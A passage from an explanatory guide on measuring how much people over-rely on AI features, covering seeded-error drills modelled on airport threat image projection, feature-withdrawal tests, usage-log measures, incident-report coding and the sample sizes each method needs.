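After launch, a company can put known errors into a feature's output, take the feature away for a while, study the usage logs, or look for signs of reliance in incident reports. These methods measure different things, and any of them can make people look more careful than they are.

### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have used a kind of seeded-failure test for over 20 years. Real bombs are extremely rare in passengers' bags, so an airport can't judge its security officers by how many they find. With threat image projection (TIP), the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the machine added one. If it did, the officer examines the bag again without the added image.

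The airport records each officer's hit rate, the share of projected threats they catch. At many airports, under EU rules, officers whose rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. The US Transportation Security Administration says in *Threat Image Projection* that it uses the results to shape its training.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport. It compared the officers' hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers with higher hit rates were more likely to pass the covert tests, so hit rates on projected threats give some indication of how well officers detect real ones. But officers caught only 79% of the items in covert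 tests, a lower rate than for projected threats.

One reason may be that some projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images. About 34% showed a visual flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the machine had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but 8% when it had added it to a bag. A company that seeds errors into a feature's output should therefore copy mistakes the feature has made, or it may only find out how well people spot something odd.

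Seeding errors can also change the behaviour being measured. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, and airports use threat image projection (TIP) partly so that screeners see threats more often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and set its error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the tool less. If a company seeds errors into one in 20 outputs of a feature that is normally wrong once in 1,000, it will learn how people behave with a feature that is wrong about 50 times as often.

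TIP hit rates also leave out false alarms, so an officer who stopped every bag would have a perfect score. A seeded-failure test should therefore count how often people reject correct outputs too.

### Reliance drills for AI

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar test for AI advice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes the AI's output worse and checks whether the user notices. The paper compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

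Their main example is an AI that drafts doctors' replies to patients. In about one in 1,000 drafts, the AI would insert a small but important medical error. If a doctor tried to send that draft, the software would block the email and warn the doctor. Only doctors who kept missing errors would have to take a course.

Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A doctor who misses an error in the AI's advice isn't necessarily over-reliant, because they might have made the same mistake without it. To find out, the company could give the same cases to similar doctors without the AI. If 20% of them get a dose wrong, compared with 50% of doctors whose AI was deliberately set to suggest a wrong dose, the AI's advice raised the error rate by about 30 percentage points.

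Researchers can also keep the error the same and change who seems to have made it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it.

The seeded errors should include some that nothing else will reveal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail, but often missed those that passed it, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic tests, and others saw evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it. A drill that used only visible failures would have overstated how well these participants supervised the agent.

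### Ethics and simulation

A drill deceives the people it tests and could hurt someone else if nobody catches the error. Hunter and colleagues suggest managers avoid drills during emergencies, let doctors suspend them, and check for harm afterwards. Managers should also explain each drill to the people involved, who might otherwise become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools the company doesn't monitor. A company can reduce the deception by announcing that drills will happen without giving dates. The officers in Buser's study knew TIP was monitoring them, and their TIP results still predicted their results on covert tests.

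Some work is too dangerous for live drills. Hunter and colleagues give the example of nuclear command and control, where they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Simulation is safer but less realistic. Doctors in a simulator don't face the pressure of other patients waiting, and the test materials may also differ from those used in practice. For example, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology trainees on written descriptions of breast scans rather than the scans, so its conclusions may not apply to reading real scans.

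Researchers have not yet established whether drills make people safer. Hunter and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a randomised trial in which about 150 medical students would work without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills. Later experiments such as *Looks Fine to Me* planted errors to measure oversight but did not test whether repeated drills improve it.

### What a perfect score proves

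Suppose a company seeds 30 errors and people catch them all. If the true miss rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

At 95% confidence, people could therefore be missing nearly 10% of errors. To show that they miss fewer than 1%, the company would need 299 seeded errors with no misses.

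With one drill per 1,000 emails, a doctor who sends 40 emails a day would encounter a drill about every 25 working days and would need more than three years to reach 30. A hospital could reach that number much sooner by combining results from many doctors, but the results would describe the group rather than any one doctor.

Airports have the same difficulty even though they collect far more data. Psychologists rate a test's reliability from 0 to 1, based on how much of the variation in people's scores reflects real differences between them rather than chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score will have consequences for an individual. Buser and colleagues found that reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 projected threats per officer, depending on the half-year. The number was highest in the last half-year of the study, when most officers did so well that their TIP scores barely differed.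 In that period, 82% of officers saw too few projected threats to meet the threshold. A company that runs a drill every month or so has no sound basis for disciplining someone who fails one.

### Taking the feature away

A withdrawal test ideally has a baseline phase before people get the feature, an exposure phase in which they use it normally, and a removal phase. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial followed this plan, with each endoscopist aiming to do at least 100 procedures in each phase. A company that launched a feature without recording a baseline can compare its staff with those at a similar site that hasn't adopted it, but the two groups may have differed before the launch.

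Even with a baseline, performance can change for reasons other than reliance. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists gained an average of 17 months' experience between the baseline and removal phases. They also found fewer polyps in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and the share of these patients fell from 26% to 15%. A comparison group that worked without the feature over the same months would show how much performance would have changed anyway.

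The timing of the test should match the danger. A company worried about a sudden outage should measure how well people work in their first hours without the feature, and give them little warning because they might practise beforehand. A second test some weeks later can show whether any drop in performance lasts.

Withdrawal tests need many cases. Suppose people find a problem in 28% of cases before using a feature, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases it needs in each period is

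*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.28, *p*₂ is 0.22 and *p̄* is their average, 0.25. The answer is about 816. To detect a fall half as large, from 28% to 25%, the company would need about 3,400.

Professional researchers can also end up with too few procedures. Pedersen and colleagues wanted to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, which takes about 1,375 procedures in each phase by this formula. They calculated that each experience group needed 688, which would have given each group only about a 50% chance of detecting the rise. They later enlarged the trial, but the less experienced group did only 476 procedures in the removal phase.

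The formula treats every case as independent, but one operator's cases have a lot in common. Comparing operators with their own earlier results removes lasting differences between them, but not differences in how much they change. Between the baseline and removal phases, changes in the detection rates of the six experienced Norwegian endoscopists ranged from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about 13, though some of that spread will be chance.

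Suppose operators' true changes vary with a standard deviation of five points. With ten operators, the company would need about 1,800 cases in each period instead of 816. With only five, no number of cases would support a conclusion about operators in general, because the result would depend too much on which five took part. The company would do better to recruit more operators than to collect more cases from the same few.

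### What usage logs can show

Logs are easy to collect because the feature can record them automatically. The most obvious measure of reliance is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that people accept. But a 95% acceptance rate could mean that people check carefully and the feature is usually right, or that they accept almost everything without looking.

Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong.

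| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted | 940 of 950 | 902 of 950 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 10 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Acceptance rate when correct | 99% | 95% |
| Acceptance rate when wrong | 20% | 96% |

The acceptance rate for correct suggestions measures justified trust, and the rate for wrong ones is a simple measure of neglect. Team A can usually tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. Team B accepts both at about the same rate, so any checking it does isn't helping. Some wrong suggestions would fool anyone, so the company should also find out how often people make the same mistakes without the feature.

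To calculate these rates, the company needs to know which suggestions were wrong. An independent reviewer can check a random sample of all suggestions, including those that nobody questioned. At a 5% error rate, finding 30 wrong suggestions requires reviewing about 600.

Overall accuracy can stay almost the same when people use a model's help, even if they do much worse on the items the model gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe actions by an AI agent. Groups of three were right on 62.5% of items without help and 61.7% with a model's suggested answers. But on items the model got wrong when it worked alone, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. Higher accuracy on the other items offset most of this loss. The researchers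 did not randomly assign people to work with or without help, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

Serious errors may also need to be counted separately. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied people checking research papers and found that those with AI assistance did no worse on most outcomes but found fewer major errors.

A person who agrees with an AI's suggestion might have reached the same answer alone, so agreement doesn't always show reliance. Researchers can separate the two by recording the person's answer before showing them the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes two measures that use this first answer. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is what fraction of the way people move towards the AI's estimate. Somebody who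 first estimates 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 160 has moved 60% of the way. But people who have to answer first may think harder than they normally would, so these measures may understate how much they usually rely on the AI.

Other log measures have similar problems:

- **Checking time.** Someone who approves a draft in three seconds can't have read a full page. But three minutes may include a phone call, and an expert may need only ten seconds for a short note.
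- **Edits.** The company can measure how much text people change before they approve it. Changing the style of every sentence produces a large number even if a wrong dose is still there.
- **Overrides.** People may reject fewer suggestions because the feature has improved, because they have stopped checking, or because each rejection now requires a form. Reviewers should work out how many of the overrides were right.

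People can put in effort and still misjudge an AI's output. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, researchers describe nurses who did not reliably recognise when an AI's predictions about patients were wrong. The researchers did not think the nurses were lazy or had consciously left the decisions to the AI. A log could show these nurses spending plenty of time on each patient without revealing the problem.

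Logs also cover only what people do with the feature. The factory's ranking tool can record that a technician opened the list and repaired the top ten machines, but not that the same technician, doing the old inspection round, would have noticed a cracked bracket on a machine ranked near the bottom.

### Finding reliance in incident reports

Many incident forms have a field for the component that failed. If a feature gives a wrong answer, the investigator can name it as the cause. But if the feature works as designed and someone has stopped checking for a hazard it doesn't cover, the form has no place to record that, and the investigator may put "human error". In the earlier factory calculation, a search for tool failures would find only three of the 128 missed hazards.

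To make reliance visible, an investigator should record four more things, even if the feature seems to have worked:

| What to record | Questions to ask | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature state | Was it on, off, unavailable or wrong? What was it showing? | Logs and saved screens |
| Operator's expectation | What did the operator think the feature was doing, or would do next? | An early interview, before the operator learns what the investigators have found |
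| Skipped checks | Which checks did people leave out, and do they usually leave them out? | Work records and observation of ordinary shifts |
| Recent unaided practice | When did the operator last do the task without the feature? | Training records and logs |

Users can be wrong about whether a feature is on. A football coach reached for his phone thinking his car was steering itself, but the system was off. A reporting form with only a question about malfunctions would not have recorded his reliance on the system.

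Investigators should also look at days when nothing went wrong. If technicians skip the bottom of the list every week, the skipped check is better evidence about the factory's staffing than about the technician on duty when the bracket broke. Comparing the day of the accident with ordinary days also helps investigators avoid the circular reasoning that Dekker criticised, in which they treat the accident itself as the evidence of complacency.

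Few researchers have tried to count reliance across a whole database. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* includes one attempt, using 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. Three language models read each report's title and description, and the researchers counted an incident as overreliance only if all three agreed, which gave 147 incidents, or 11%.

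This may be a serious undercount. One of the researchers read 100 of the reports without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 78. The researcher found overreliance in 11 of the 63 reports the models had put in the other category. If that proportion held for the whole database, the total would be about 310, more than twice the published count. This estimate is rough because the paper describes a sample split evenly between the two categories but reports results for a 37–63 split. Short descriptions may also leave out what the operator expected or which checks they skipped, so any coder, human or model, may miss some cases.

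Automatic coding can also overcount incidents. In July 2026, the OECD's incident monitor listed its entry *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) as an "AI Incident". The entry describes a study in which people who relied on flawed AI answers became less accurate and more confident. The monitor classified the effect on participants as harm to health. A count that treated these entries as real-world accidents would include a study of reliance.

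A company can discover a type of problem from reports, but it can't tell how common the problem is without a record of how often people used the feature safely. A rise in reports after staff training may only mean that staff have learned to recognise reliance.

### When the results are ambiguous

Before testing, the company should decide how often people must catch the feature's errors for the safety case to hold, and what it will do if the results are inconclusive. If people can miss no more than 10% of errors, catching 30 out of 30 seeded errors is barely enough to show that they meet that standard. If they miss one, the observed miss rate is only 3%, but the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

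That result doesn't show that people are failing, but the company shouldn't count on the safeguard until there is better evidence, because the safety case depends on it working. A test with 46 seeded errors could include one miss and still meet the standard. The company should choose the larger number in advance, because a poor safeguard may eventually pass if the company keeps adding tests until it gets a good result.

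In the meantime, the factory could restore part of the old check by having technicians inspect some machines every month regardless of their ranking. They could inspect all 12 hoists, because a falling load can kill someone, and ten other machines chosen at random from the bottom of the list. The inspections would catch some faults, give newer technicians practice and show how many problems the ranking misses.

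If the methods give conflicting results, the company should consider what each one measured. People who catch seeded errors but do badly in a withdrawal test may be good supervisors who need support during outages. People who approve very quickly, according to the logs, but still catch realistic seeded errors may simply be experienced. If the logs show long checks and many edits but people miss the seeded errors, the company should give more weight to the misses.

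Some safeguards have to be so reliable that no practical test could show that people are reliable enough. In those cases, the company should add protection that doesn't depend on anyone's attention, such as a load sensor that stops the hoist.
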